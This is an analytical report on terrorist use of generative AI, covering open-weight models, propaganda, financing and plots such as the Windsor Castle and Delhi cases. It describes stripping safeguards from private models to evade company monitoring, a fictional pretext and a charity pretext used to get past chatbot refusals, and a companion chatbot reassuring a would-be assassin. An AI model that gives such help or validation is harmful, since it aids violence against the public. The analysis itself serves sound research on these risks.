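Chatbots do best on availability, but access is limited in some countries that face severe terrorist threats. Only 13% of people in Chad and fewer than 20% in Mozambique used the internet in 2025. On capability, the sceptical scholars find that chatbots speed up propaganda and research on targets, but see little evidence that they let terrorists do anything new. Terrorists could already study a place from a laptop with maps, photographs and official websites. On effect, the scholars doubt that more propaganda will produce many more recruits, because people resist persuasion and everyone else is publishing more too.

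They also distinguish between communication and weapons. Terrorists were quick to exploit newspapers in the nineteenth century, television in the twentieth and social media in the twenty-first, but they have been far more conservative about how they attack. If so, AI should spread quickly in propaganda and slowly in attack methods. Fishman's memory of al-Qaeda in 2007 suggests that adoption can be slow even in communication.

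The sceptics' case has two weaknesses. Newman and Clarke wrote their criteria for weapons, and a chatbot that gives advice is not a weapon. "Destructive" is a sensible test of a bomb, but a chatbot can score zero on it and still help someone choose a better time and place for a knife attack. Attackers could keep choosing familiar weapons and still plan better.

The line between efficiency and new capability is also less clear for a lone attacker than for an organisation. An organisation that saves a month of research finishes sooner, but a lone attacker who faces a month of difficult reading may give up, so saving that month could decide whether the attack happens. Broekaert and Clarke likewise warn that small gains in efficiency can add up to large effects over time. However, nobody has measured how many people would give up without the time saved.

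### The argument from open-weight models

One reply to the sceptics is to accept nearly all of their reasoning but treat terrorists' preference for ordinary tools as a reason to worry. If terrorists like technology that is cheap, available, adaptable and hard to detect, an open-weight model without safeguards should suit them very well, and people can remove the safeguards from these models. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer needs no account, and no company can read the questions, block the answers or cut off access.

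Broekaert and Clarke looked at discussions on Islamic State's main chat server up to April 2026 and found a supporter recommending locally run chatbots because they would not pass questions to companies that might report them. Such models are often less capable than the best commercial ones, but Fishman argues that they are good enough for many terrorist purposes, since terrorists will often accept results too imprecise for an army.

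The argument is strongest on secrecy and weaker on ease of use. The most capable open models are too large for a home computer, and the smaller ones know less and make more mistakes. Someone with enough computing power could host a large model for others, but the attacker would have to trust a stranger with the same incriminating questions. A private model hides the conversation but not the purchases and travel that follow.

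People also don't always choose the most secure tool. The Indian charge sheet over the Delhi bombing names ChatGPT, whose developer can monitor how people use it. Many attackers may care more about convenience than privacy, especially those who act on impulse. Some attackers in the American records planned their attacks in less than a day, and someone acting that quickly is unlikely to set up their own AI model.

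The lack of known attacks planned with private models gives the sceptics little support, though, because terrorists may have used such models without anyone finding out. Police often learn about a suspect's use of a commercial chatbot from the company or the account. A private model leaves no record with a company, and investigators might find traces only if they seized the right computer.

### Why release is permanent, and how much time closed models buy

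The developer of an open-weight model cannot undo its release, because other people will have downloaded the model, shared it and stored it on machines that nobody else can inspect. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in 2026, concludes that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

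A developer can release a closed model's files later, but cannot take them back once they are out. That is a reason to test for dangerous capabilities before release, but not to keep every model closed. AISI points out that open models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their own needs and rely on a version that no company can change or discontinue. Some safety research also requires access to the files.

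If open models eventually match closed ones, safeguards on closed models only delay misuse. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he counted the time from the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on the same index to the day the open model's files became public.

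The leading open model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's files came out. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it was released, and several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind.

Raschka also gives a figure of 93 days for Kimi, which includes the 29 days that had passed since Kimi's release. People who wanted a downloadable model with Fable 5.1's general level of ability had to wait 64 days. By early December, that level of ability was 93 days old, and the best open model still had not surpassed it.

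Other estimates are mostly longer, and they vary with the test:

- Epoch AI put the average gap in general capability at four months for the period since January 2026.
- AISI found a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar result for Epoch AI in October 2026.
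- *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

Private tests may be the fairer measure, because developers can train a model on public questions, intentionally or not. A model with a high overall score may also be weak in the skill an attacker needs. The delay is therefore probably between two and ten months, depending on the model and the skill.

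A few months can be useful if defenders have something specific to do with them. AISI describes the gap in cyber capability as preparation time, during which organisations can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers get equivalent tools without safeguards. It is much harder to see how a city could use three months to protect residents from better-planned knife attacks, or how a health service could prepare for a new biological threat in that time.

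The delay also applies only to the newest abilities. An attacker who needs only what the best closed models could do in 2025 no longer has to wait. Safeguards on closed models are therefore most useful for delaying dangers that only frontier models pose. When attackers want ordinary planning help, the safeguards mainly stop those who do not look for an alternative, though that may be a large group.

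### When a technology needs no special skill

The cautious-adopter argument depends on new technology being risky to try. A group that experiments with an unfamiliar weapon risks its money, its experts and its secrecy. Trying a chatbot risks very little money and requires no expert. A company may notice suspicious questions to its commercial chatbot, but it can't see questions put to a privately run model. So there is little reason to expect terrorists to be slow to ask AI for advice. Search engines and online maps are a better comparison than new weapons, because people who became terrorists already knew how to use them and no leader had to decide to adopt them.

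A person who acts on the advice still faces the old risks. However good the explanation was, a bomb may fail, and testing it may attract attention. History therefore suggests that many attackers will consult AI but most of them will go on using guns, knives, vehicles and simple bombs, perhaps with somewhat better planning. CSIS similarly expects a modest rise in the competence of less capable attackers.

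The forecast is less certain for lone attackers, because much of the historical evidence concerns organisations such as the IRA, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. An organisation has to think about its reputation, its supporters and its survival after a failed attack. A lone attacker, who may expect to die, has fewer reasons to be careful. Lone attackers also have no colleagues to learn from, a handicap that a chatbot might partly remove.

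History provides even weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. Only a handful of groups, such as Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, have made serious efforts to acquire chemical or biological weapons, and they did so without modern AI. The record since ChatGPT's release covers only about four years. If major AI-assisted attacks happened at random, at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in four years would be e^(−4*r*), which is below 5% only when *r* is greater than about 0.75. Four years without such an attack would therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate higher than about three every four years. The true rate is probably far lower, but the evidence for that has to come from attackers' goals and the obstacles they face. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant while the models keep improving.

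## Propaganda, recruitment and money: what online monitoring shows

Terrorists have adopted AI faster for propaganda than for attacks, as their use of earlier media would suggest. Researchers track this by monitoring extremist channels and saving and counting what appears there. This gives good evidence of what supporters publish, weaker evidence of who views it, and very little evidence of whether it leads anyone to join a group.

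### What supporters make with AI

Translation may be the most useful application. Broekaert and Clarke found that Islamic State supporters used chatbots to translate texts, often without saying so, and that the group's official media appear to have done the same. Writing in Asia Times in July 2026, the terrorism scholar Sara Harmouch cites a UN report from a year earlier, according to which al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate, was using AI to translate its messages into several languages. A good translation shows no sign that software produced it, so researchers probably undercount this use.

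AI translation could help terrorist groups most in languages that platforms moderate poorly. In *Coordinating Through Chaos*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, Ayad (2026) examined 500 pro-Islamic State accounts, channels and websites over a month in December 2025 and January 2026. On Facebook, Bengali-language accounts drew the most engagement for unaltered Islamic State videos and seemed to face less moderation than others. A linked Telegram channel offered more than 389 old videos with Bengali subtitles. Ayad does not say whether AI wrote the subtitles, but a group that could use AI to subtitle its archive could reach many more audiences like this one.

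Synthetic news presenters are easier to spot. After the Islamic State's attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue in Moscow on 22 March 2024, a supporter shared an AI-generated news bulletin about it on the group's chat server. According to Broekaert and Clarke, some supporters questioned whether they could justify using tools trained on unbelievers' data. Later videos blurred the presenter's face, apparently to respect a religious ban on depicting living beings. In May 2024 a supporter of Islamic State Khorasan, the group's Afghan and Pakistani branch, published similar bulletins claiming attacks in Afghanistan. CSIS describes a synthetic newsreader who appeared after an attack in Bamiyan that month, and points out that such presenters also protect the videos' makers because there is no human narrator to identify.

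Supporters also fabricate voices and pictures. GNET's researchers studied 286 AI-made or AI-enhanced images that pro-Islamic State accounts had shared by early 2024. *Making nightmares into reality* (Klepper, 2025), an Associated Press report, describes deepfake recordings of Islamic State leaders reciting scripture, citing the monitoring firm SITE Intelligence Group. Ayad found supporters turning written texts into audio and "resurrecting" dead ideologues in new videos.

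Some of the newest material is low-quality AI video that looks nothing like official propaganda. ISD's *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026) describes 150 such videos from 71 TikTok accounts, which together had more than 5.4 million views. The makers take widely popular templates, such as clips that place a person in a football crowd, and insert well-known attackers. ISD sorts the makers into three groups: committed supporters of jihadist organisations, fans of mass killers who celebrate attacks on Christians, and trolls who mainly want attention. The groups share one another's videos, so watching one is weak evidence of the viewer's politics.

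### False claims after attacks

The bulletins from Moscow and Afghanistan used artificial presenters to report real attacks, but propagandists can also fabricate events. Klepper reports that violent groups in the Middle East used fake images of bloodied, abandoned babies from the Israel-Hamas war in 2023 to recruit. *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI*, an Atlantic Council brief (Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues, 2026), attributes AI-manipulated images from the same war, including images of invented atrocities, to propagandists affiliated with Hamas.

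CSIS expects extremists to use AI after attacks to exaggerate casualties, fabricate atrocities and claim responsibility for violence they did not commit. This is mostly a forecast, and false stories already spread widely without AI. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, amateur investigators online wrongly named a university student as a suspect, and traditional media repeated the claim. AI could now produce convincing fake footage to support such a rumour.

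A false claim also needs to achieve less than a recruitment video. It can start a panic or a revenge attack if people believe it for only a few hours, and it may help terrorists simply by adding to the confusion. Evidence that propaganda rarely converts people is therefore not very reassuring about this danger.

### What groups tell their supporters

In June 2025, Islamic State Khorasan published advice on AI in a technology bulletin attached to its English-language magazine. *Light of Darkness* (Nunez-Guerra, 2025) describes the bulletin as guidance for members and sympathisers, not propaganda for outsiders. Much of the advice is mundane. One list suggested asking a chatbot for religiously acceptable business ideas, such as selling modest clothing. Broekaert and Clarke ran a detection tool on a passage urging readers to adopt AI, and the tool classified the whole passage as AI-generated.

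Al-Qaeda's supporters have their own guides, including a 2024 guide on chatbots. Harmouch, in Asia Times, finds that Islamic State networks mainly treat AI as something to master now, while parts of al-Qaeda's network also ask whether it changes the nature of war. One pro-al-Qaeda outlet devoted six instalments of a 2025 series to Arabic translations of Western writing on AI, cyberwar and technological change. Harmouch links the difference to strategy, as al-Qaeda expects to outlast a technologically superior enemy over decades, while the Islamic State wants visible results immediately.

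Such guidance is better evidence of what leaders want than of what followers do, and ISD found that the young makers of AI videos ignored it completely. Even so, in June 2026 Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that fights online threats, reported that supporters of the Islamic State and of right-wing groups regularly discussed how to use AI, and that some Telegram channels covered nothing else, according to DW. A former CIA officer told Klepper in 2025 that militant groups still saw the more sophisticated uses as "aspirational".

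The Khorasan branch's English-language magazine, *Voice of Khurasan*, also declined despite the availability of AI. Ingram (2026) found that it came out almost every month from January 2022 to March 2025, then only once more that year. He attributes this to the cumulative effect of counterterrorism operations. A chatbot can draft an article in seconds, but a magazine still needs people to run it, and they can be arrested or killed. The branch produces most of its propaganda in South and Central Asian languages, so its total output may have fallen less.

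### Views and recruits

ISD counted 5.4 million views of the AI videos, an average of 36,000 each. Supporters also reach large audiences with old footage. In Ayad's study, a Bengali-language Facebook account drew 359,000 views in a month with eight clips of official Islamic State videos, or about 45,000 each. Another Facebook page posted 126 videos, mostly cut from official footage, and averaged about 4,800 views. The average for the AI videos falls between these two, but the platforms, languages and audiences all differed, so it is unclear from these figures whether AI attracted any extra viewers.

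Ayad found that individual Islamic State influencers were getting higher engagement than ISD had previously recorded. He could not tell whether the cause was weaker moderation, the way the platforms work or a change in the supporters' tactics. Follower counts can also mislead. The largest Telegram channel in the study had more than 286,000 subscribers, but it seems to have been about a married couple's life until a pro-Islamic State outlet took it over in October 2025, so many of them may not have signed up for Islamic State content.

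Communication research also gives reasons to doubt propaganda's effect. Researchers have largely abandoned the early "magic bullet" theory, which held that a message changed the mind of everyone it reached, because people choose what to watch, interpret it through what they already believe, and talk it over with friends and family who may disagree. Terrorists also have to compete for attention with everyone else who uses AI to publish more. CSIS adds that most propaganda fails and that extremists' brutality and infighting often put people off.

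These objections are stronger against mass radicalisation than against a small increase in terrorism, because terrorism needs so few people. If, purely for illustration, one view in a million led to an attack, the videos in ISD's sample would have caused about five attacks, but any study of their average effect on viewers would have detected no effect. Platforms can also help propaganda reach the unusual people who are receptive to it. After ISD's researchers watched five of the videos, TikTok began recommending similar ones, although the researchers had not set out to test the algorithm.

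Cosgrove and colleagues are more alarmed. They argue that the time between radicalisation and violence has shrunk over the past 25 years, and that AI could shorten it further while exposing more people to propaganda. Their examples support the claim about the past 25 years better than the claim about AI. A man who stood trial over a plan to attack a Taylor Swift concert in Vienna had downloaded bomb instructions from an Islamic State website, which required no AI. They also accept that radicalisation does not directly cause violence, and that people who act for a group often need encouragement from another person.

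### What a group can lose

A group that relies on AI may hurt itself in two ways. Its supporters may think less of it for using AI, which Stephane Baele and Lewys Brace, who study AI and extremism, call "legitimacy hazard". Its material or its producers may also come to seem fake, which they call "authenticity depletion". A movement caught faking a sermon could suffer both.

Jihadist groups are especially exposed to the first drawback because they claim religious authority. Harmouch, in Asia Times, describes posts on al-Qaeda-linked channels arguing that relying on AI for religious research shows ignorance. Other jihadist groups reportedly ridiculed Islamic State Khorasan for declaring AI a religious duty, which may be why it withdrew the ruling.

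The second drawback could grow as imitation improves. Once supporters know that anyone can fake a recording of a dead leader speaking, they have reason to doubt genuine recordings too. Militants linked to al-Qaeda have already warned one another that deepfakes could be used to infiltrate or manipulate their online discussions.

Neither drawback seems to deter the young people who make TikTok videos. They have no reputation for scholarship to lose, and viewers don't mistake a SpongeBob cartoon for an official statement. ISD quotes a UN monitoring team that found "some evidence" that ideology matters less in recruiting younger people, and that violence itself can be the attraction. If so, propagandists may lose the least by using AI when their audience is young.

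### Chatbots as companions

A chatbot can respond to one person for months, unlike propaganda that sends the same message to many people. CSIS considers this perhaps the most socially significant effect of AI on terrorism. People have often entered extremist movements through friends, relatives or recruiters who answered their questions and made them feel understood. A chatbot could do some of this too, by validating a grievance, easing doubts and keeping the person engaged. It is therefore unclear whether the encouragement that Cosgrove and colleagues discuss has to come from another person or could come from a chatbot.

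Extremists could build a chatbot to recruit people. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, told Politico that he "would not be surprised" to see this take off, according to Harici's *ISIL orders supporters to master AI as a religious obligation*. An ordinary companion chatbot could also agree with a user who is already moving towards violence. Jaswant Singh Chail, for example, told a chatbot he treated as a girlfriend about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. This second scenario does not require a terrorist group, and propaganda monitors would not see the conversation.

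It is hard to establish that a chatbot caused anyone's radicalisation. Someone already drawn to violence may seek a sympathetic listener, so using the chatbot could be a symptom of radicalisation rather than its cause. Researchers usually learn about these cases afterwards, when suspects and their families are reconstructing events from memory. Researchers also disagree about when radicalisation begins and ends, so it is difficult to tell whether a chatbot sped it up.

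Extremist violence is so rare that any effect of chatbots would be hard to detect even in an ideal comparison. Suppose researchers followed 100,000 isolated people who confided in chatbots and 100,000 otherwise identical people who did not, and ten people in the first group and five in the second later committed extremist violence. The rate in the first group would be double, but with only 15 cases, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time if chatbots made no difference. Researchers could instead measure attitudes, which change far more often, but most people with extreme attitudes never become violent.

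The main monitoring studies of 2025 and 2026 did not make such comparisons. Ayad counted accounts, followers and views, and ISD classified AI videos and the people who made them. Neither study tracked what viewers did afterwards. It is reasonable to think that a chatbot could reinforce some people's path to violence, but the size of this effect cannot yet be reasonably estimated. CSIS cautions that most isolated people do not become terrorists and that any influence from AI would operate alongside social, political and psychological causes.

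### Fundraising and fraud

Supporters may be able to earn money directly from their posts. Ayad found 105 pro-Islamic State accounts that used Facebook's "professional mode", which makes some users eligible for payment, depending on their location and follower count. He could not confirm that Facebook had paid any of these accounts.

The fullest treatment of AI and terrorist money is Blazakis's *Terrorist Financing in the Age of Large Language Models*, a February 2026 briefing from the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank. Blazakis separates direct misuse, such as writing fundraising appeals, from indirect misuse, such as committing fraud to raise money or hiding where it came from. He argues that language models could greatly reduce the cost of persuasion and deception, but acknowledges that confirmed public examples of direct use by terrorist financiers "remain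 limited". Most of the demonstrated cases he cites involve states or unidentified fraudsters.

Alexe (2026) writes in *Agentic Smurfing* that by late 2025 Islamic State Khorasan and fundraisers affiliated with Hamas had begun to move cryptocurrency in more automated, rapid patterns, and that AI agents could take over the work. "Smurfing" means splitting a large sum into many small payments so that none attracts attention. Ordinary software can also split payments automatically, so the pattern alone is not evidence of AI.

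| Possible use | What people have already done | What remains a projection for terrorists |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive messages | North Korean and Iranian state-linked hackers used AI to help trick their targets | Terrorists doing the same to raise money |
| Fake identities | People tried to pass financial companies' identity checks with deepfakes | Terrorist financiers opening accounts this way |
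| Synthetic news | Islamic State supporters made AI broadcasts | Broadcasts that bring in donations |
| Appeals and fake charities | Terrorists and fraudsters ran both long before AI | AI-written appeals tailored to each group of donors |
| Moving money | Fundraisers adopted more automated cryptocurrency transfers, according to Alexe | AI agents planning and making the transfers |

Blazakis also gave the chatbots Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT two openly suspicious requests, one for Hamas fundraising material and one for help with laundering drug money, supposedly for a novel. All three refused both requests. He finds this only modestly reassuring, because a real fundraiser would probably claim to represent a humanitarian charity. A terrorist front could ask for the same leaflet as an honest charity, and only tracing the money would reveal the difference. He therefore also wants banks to watch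 for sudden rises in donations after violent events and to look closely at unknown charities working in conflict zones.

Extra money would matter more to organisations than to lone attackers, whose plots can cost almost nothing. CSIS expects AI to help terrorists mainly with fraud, through fake charities, forged documents and online scams, rather than with sophisticated new kinds of finance. It also expects the benefits to be uneven. Terrorist groups are generally worse at fraud than criminals who specialise in it, and banks' and governments' systems for detecting it are also improving.

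## Plots and attacks in which a chatbot was used

Police can sometimes read private chatbot conversations that online monitoring misses, after seizing a phone or obtaining the company's records. Some of what they find appears in court papers. These cases confirm that people preparing violence do consult chatbots. They are much weaker evidence that chatbots made the violence worse, because the attackers in the best-documented cases either needed little technical help or could get it elsewhere.

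### Twelve plots or more than thirty

The twelve plots that Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova analysed for ICCT in October 2026 all come from Europe and North America. They chose cases in which someone used generative AI to prepare violence, and left out the much more common use of AI to make or spread propaganda. By their count, at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI have come to light in the two regions since the beginning of 2025.

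The authors conclude that AI already facilitates terrorism and is "quickly becoming a key feature" of it. The first claim is hard to dispute if "facilitates" means only that plotters found chatbots useful, but a dozen plots are limited evidence for the second, much larger claim. The public may also know little about how AI was allegedly used, as in one recent case the authors describe. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack with an extremist motive. They alleged that the teenager had used AI in the "potential planning" of the attack, but released few other details.

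A separate database gives a better idea of what plotters want from AI. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) found three main uses in that year's cases. Plotters used AI to learn about subjects from avoiding detection to explosives. They used it to visualise an attack, for example by generating pictures of the scene they had in mind. They also refined their plans by asking follow-up questions and getting answers that fitted their own situation. A book or website can serve the first purpose about as well as a chatbot, but it can't answer follow-up questions.

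DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) mentions foiled plots and deadly or destructive attacks in countries including the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria. In Pirkkala, Finland, a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates in May 2025 had used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto. According to GNET, he also used generative AI to prepare for the attack. The following month, New York police arrested a man for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks, and he claimed he had "used AI" to help make it.

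*AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), a press release from Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, gives a much larger count. By July 2026 the group's tracker listed more than 30 public cases in which AI had acted as an "operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

Tech Against Terrorism's tracker has a wider scope than ICCT's analysis because it includes "mass violence" as well as terrorism and violent extremism, so an attacker with no political or ideological aim can qualify. It could cover the mass school shooting that an 18-year-old carried out in British Columbia in February 2026, whatever the motive. According to DW, the province plans to sue OpenAI for failing to report the attacker's violent ChatGPT activity. Newer cases don't explain the difference between the figures, since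 Tech Against Terrorism published its figure almost four months before ICCT published its analysis.

Tech Against Terrorism also states no regional limit. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that the organisation cites the November 2025 Delhi bombing, which is outside the regions ICCT chose. Neither count is wrong, but a reader who saw "twelve" in one article and "more than thirty" in another might wrongly conclude that the problem had nearly tripled.

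The figure of 70 deaths counts everyone who died in attacks linked to AI, including any who would have died even if the attacker had not had AI. A gunman who asked a chatbot one trivial question and then killed ten people could add ten to the total. Estimating how many deaths AI caused would require examining what the chatbot contributed in each case. Four of the better-documented cases show how difficult that is.

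### Windsor Castle, December 2021

The case with the fullest public record is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, an intruder with a crossbow whom police arrested at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, nearly a year before ChatGPT was released. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) sets out the sequence of events in detail, drawing on Chail's journal, his messages and six days of psychiatric evidence.

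In early 2021, Chail formed a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre by British-led troops at Amritsar. That spring he applied for police and military jobs, partly to get close to the royal family. By September he was searching online for the royal Christmas arrangements, and on 9 November he bought the crossbow. He did not join Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, until 2 December. There he created a chatbot he called Sarai, and the two exchanged more than 5,000 messages before his arrest, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

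He mostly sought the chatbot's approval. He told it that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. Later he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the reply was reassuring. Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence thought the chatbot could have encouraged him. One said its supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions, and another said his loneliness, depression and suicidal state made him particularly vulnerable to encouragement.

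Chail already had the motive, the plan and the weapon when he got the app, so the chatbot did not give him the idea. Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by the day of the attack but had first thought of killing the Queen earlier that year, before he became ill. The chatbot may have strengthened his resolve in the last three weeks, though nobody can say whether he would have given up without it.

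The chatbot may also have helped to stop Chail. On 11 December, when he said that he would probably die, it replied that his purpose was to live. Chail later told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, and then walked up to an officer to surrender. His account may be unreliable, because a defendant has reason to say that he changed his mind before he was caught, and Chail was in a psychiatric hospital when he gave it. The judge nevertheless accepted that remembering the message led Chail to abandon the plan. If so, the chatbot both encouraged the plot and gave him a reason to stop, though nobody had designed it to do either.

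Chail received a nine-year sentence, which he was to begin in hospital.

### Las Vegas, January 2025

On New Year's Day 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. Seven people had minor injuries and the hotel suffered almost no damage. Six days later police announced that he had used ChatGPT to prepare. He had asked it about explosives, ammunition and a point of Arizona law, according to Michigan Public's *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025).

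The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of generative AI a "game-changer" and said this was the first case he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device. In a statement carried by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025), OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given "information already publicly available on the Internet" and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

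A police chief may overrate a new finding in an investigation, and a company whose chatbot was used by a bomber has every reason to call its answers harmless. However, the other facts fit OpenAI's account better. Livelsberger had years of military training and had deployed to Afghanistan twice, so advice should have mattered less to him than to an untrained novice. The explosion also did little harm. Officials still weren't sure what had set it off, and thought it could have been the flash from his own gun. If so, it is unclear whether the device worked as he intended, let alone whether ChatGPT had improved it.

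McMahill also spoke early in the investigation. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reported that investigators had yet to recover information from a laptop, a phone and a watch. Those devices might have held other research that would show how much of the bomber's research was done with ChatGPT.

It is debatable whether this was terrorism. In his notes, Livelsberger called the explosion a "wake up call" for the country, which suggests a political message, but he also wrote that he wanted to unburden himself of the friends he had lost and the lives he had taken. The FBI concluded that it was probably a suicide. He had no criminal record, and neither the FBI nor the Las Vegas police had known of him. His questions to ChatGPT may have been among the few advance signs of his plan.

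### Palm Springs, May 2025

Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, died when he set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The blast damaged buildings on several blocks but killed nobody else, according to a *New York Times* report in the AI Incident Database's *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025). Prosecutors called the bombing domestic terrorism.

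Public information about the chatbot comes from a criminal complaint against Daniel Park, from Washington State, whom the U.S. Department of Justice charged with sending Bartkus large amounts of explosive ingredients. The complaint cites records from an AI chat application, which The Blaze, a conservative news site, describes as evidence that Bartkus had researched how to make powerful explosions. He did this research in January, nearly four months before the attack and three days before Park came to stay with him for two weeks, as the Los Angeles Times (2025) also reports.

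A chatbot might have taught Bartkus something he needed, but if the allegations are true, he also had a supplier, Park, who shared his views, stayed in his house and owned several sets of written instructions for explosives. Park had bought the first of his materials in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. The purchase suggests that his interest in explosives didn't depend on AI, though it doesn't prove that he was already thinking of a bombing.

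The chatbot seems to have been one of several sources, and losing it would probably have inconvenienced Bartkus less than losing Park, who could send him parcels. The January research may still have given Bartkus the confidence to go ahead, or raised questions that he then put to Park. A full transcript might show whether it did, but the date and subject of a conversation aren't enough to tell.

### Delhi, November 2025

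The Delhi bombing was by far the deadliest of the four. A car bomb exploded near the Red Fort on 10 November 2025 and killed 11 people, according to IANS's *Red Fort bomb blast case*. On 14 May 2026 India's National Investigation Agency filed a 7,500-page charge sheet against ten people, including the alleged mastermind, Umer Un Nabi, who died in the blast. The agency links the cell to an al-Qaeda offshoot.

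Another of the accused, Jasir Bilal Wani, allegedly used ChatGPT and YouTube. According to The Week's *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?* (2026), he followed online tutorials and AI-generated answers throughout his experiments. The agency calls this the "democratisation of terror technology".

However, the most specific allegation, which CSIS quotes from the charge sheet, is about learning to make a rocket. India TV (2026), relying on the Press Trust of India's reading of the document, says that the accused built one and tested it in a forest in Kashmir. The attack that killed people in Delhi on 10 November used a car bomb instead. Knowledge about explosives can carry over from one device to the other, and The Week describes Wani's research as covering more than rockets. Even so, the published accounts don't trace any answer from ChatGPT to the car bomb.

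Wani was also not working alone. According to the agency, he stayed at a university campus outside Delhi two or three times in 2024 and 2025 to provide "technical support", so the other members evidently regarded him as the specialist. A group with a specialist and somewhere to experiment can learn from its own failures, as the Islamic State's bomb makers did long before chatbots. ChatGPT may have saved Wani some time, but according to the charge sheet he was also watching tutorials on YouTube.

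These are allegations from an investigating agency, and much of what the public knows about them comes from unnamed officials, such as those cited in Deccan Chronicle's *NIA*. If a court accepts the allegations, the Delhi case will be a well-documented example of a terrorist cell using a chatbot for technical help before a deadly attack. But a verdict might not settle what difference ChatGPT made, because guilt doesn't depend on it.

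### What the cases would need to show

None of the four attackers or groups clearly lacked something that only a chatbot could provide. Chail needed no technical help to fire a crossbow, Livelsberger was a trained soldier, Bartkus allegedly had an accomplice with instructions and materials, and the Delhi cell had its own specialist. Evidence of uplift would be stronger if someone with no training or accomplices built a complicated weapon that worked, and their messages showed the chatbot solving problems they had been unable to solve using other sources. The New York subway case might slightly resemble this, but a suspect's remark that he "used AI" is too little evidence to judge. GNET also finds it difficult to determine what specific difference generative AI made in that case, in Las Vegas or in Pirkkala.

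Some specialists think the important change is that chatbots can converse with plotters, not that they provide information. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, told DW that a determined person will eventually find most information, but that a manual is very different from "a bomb-making coach". Rueben Dass of RSIS notes that plotters used to get support from "virtual planners", members of a group in a conflict zone who contacted people on social media and urged them to attack. He thinks some lone attackers now turn to ChatGPT for that support, but he doesn't think AI has replaced the human planners.

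If Dass is right, chatbots' effect on the number of attacks depends on whether the people using them would otherwise have found a human planner. Someone who would never have found one may have gained a good deal from a chatbot, but a person who already had one may have gained little except privacy from the intelligence services watching that planner. Case files rarely show which kind of person was involved. Dass doubts that AI will make attacks more successful or much more numerous, and mainly expects more of them to involve AI in some way.

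### The limits of case reports

Counts of known cases lag well behind events. The judge set out Chail's messages in detail at his sentencing, 21 months after his arrest, and the Delhi charge sheet took six months. Police in Las Vegas disclosed the ChatGPT questions within a week, but the only suspect was dead, so no trial would test the police account. Elsewhere, security agencies often withhold details. Many plots from 2026 are therefore probably missing from ICCT's and Tech Against Terrorism's figures. Part of the apparent surge in 2025 may also have come from investigators learning to look for chatbot records, which few would have thought to do in 2022.

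Chat logs also survive when other traces of planning don't. A chatbot account can preserve every question with its date, while conversations in a house leave no transcript, and a book read in a library or a skill learned in the army may not appear in the case file at all. An investigator who reconstructs a plot from the surviving evidence will therefore tend to overstate the chatbot's role. If the attacker ran a model privately, the investigator may instead understate the role of AI, because the record of its use may be missing.

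The people in these files are also an unusual selection, because most of them attracted attention by attacking or getting caught. No dataset would include people who lost interest after a chatbot refused to help them, or people whom a chatbot talked out of a plot. Such cases would count in favour of chatbots and their safeguards. Plotters who avoided detection by using AI advice would be missing too. Cases from Western courts are an especially poor guide to how an armed group such as Boko Haram uses AI.

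The most serious gap is the lack of comparison with attackers who did not use AI. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counts 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots in the United States in 2025, under a broad definition that includes violence driven by personal grievances. Adding the 45 terrorist attacks in Europol's EU survey gives 119 incidents in one year. ICCT's total of at least eleven plots covers a longer period and a larger area, so on public evidence, fewer than one in ten attacks and plots involved a known operational use of AI.

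The true share is probably higher. If, for illustration, one adult in five regularly used a chatbot in 2025 and attackers were no different, about 24 of the 119 incidents would have involved a chatbot user, even if no chatbot had helped. The number of known cases could easily double or triple as chatbots spread and police search for logs more routinely, without attackers becoming any more dangerous.

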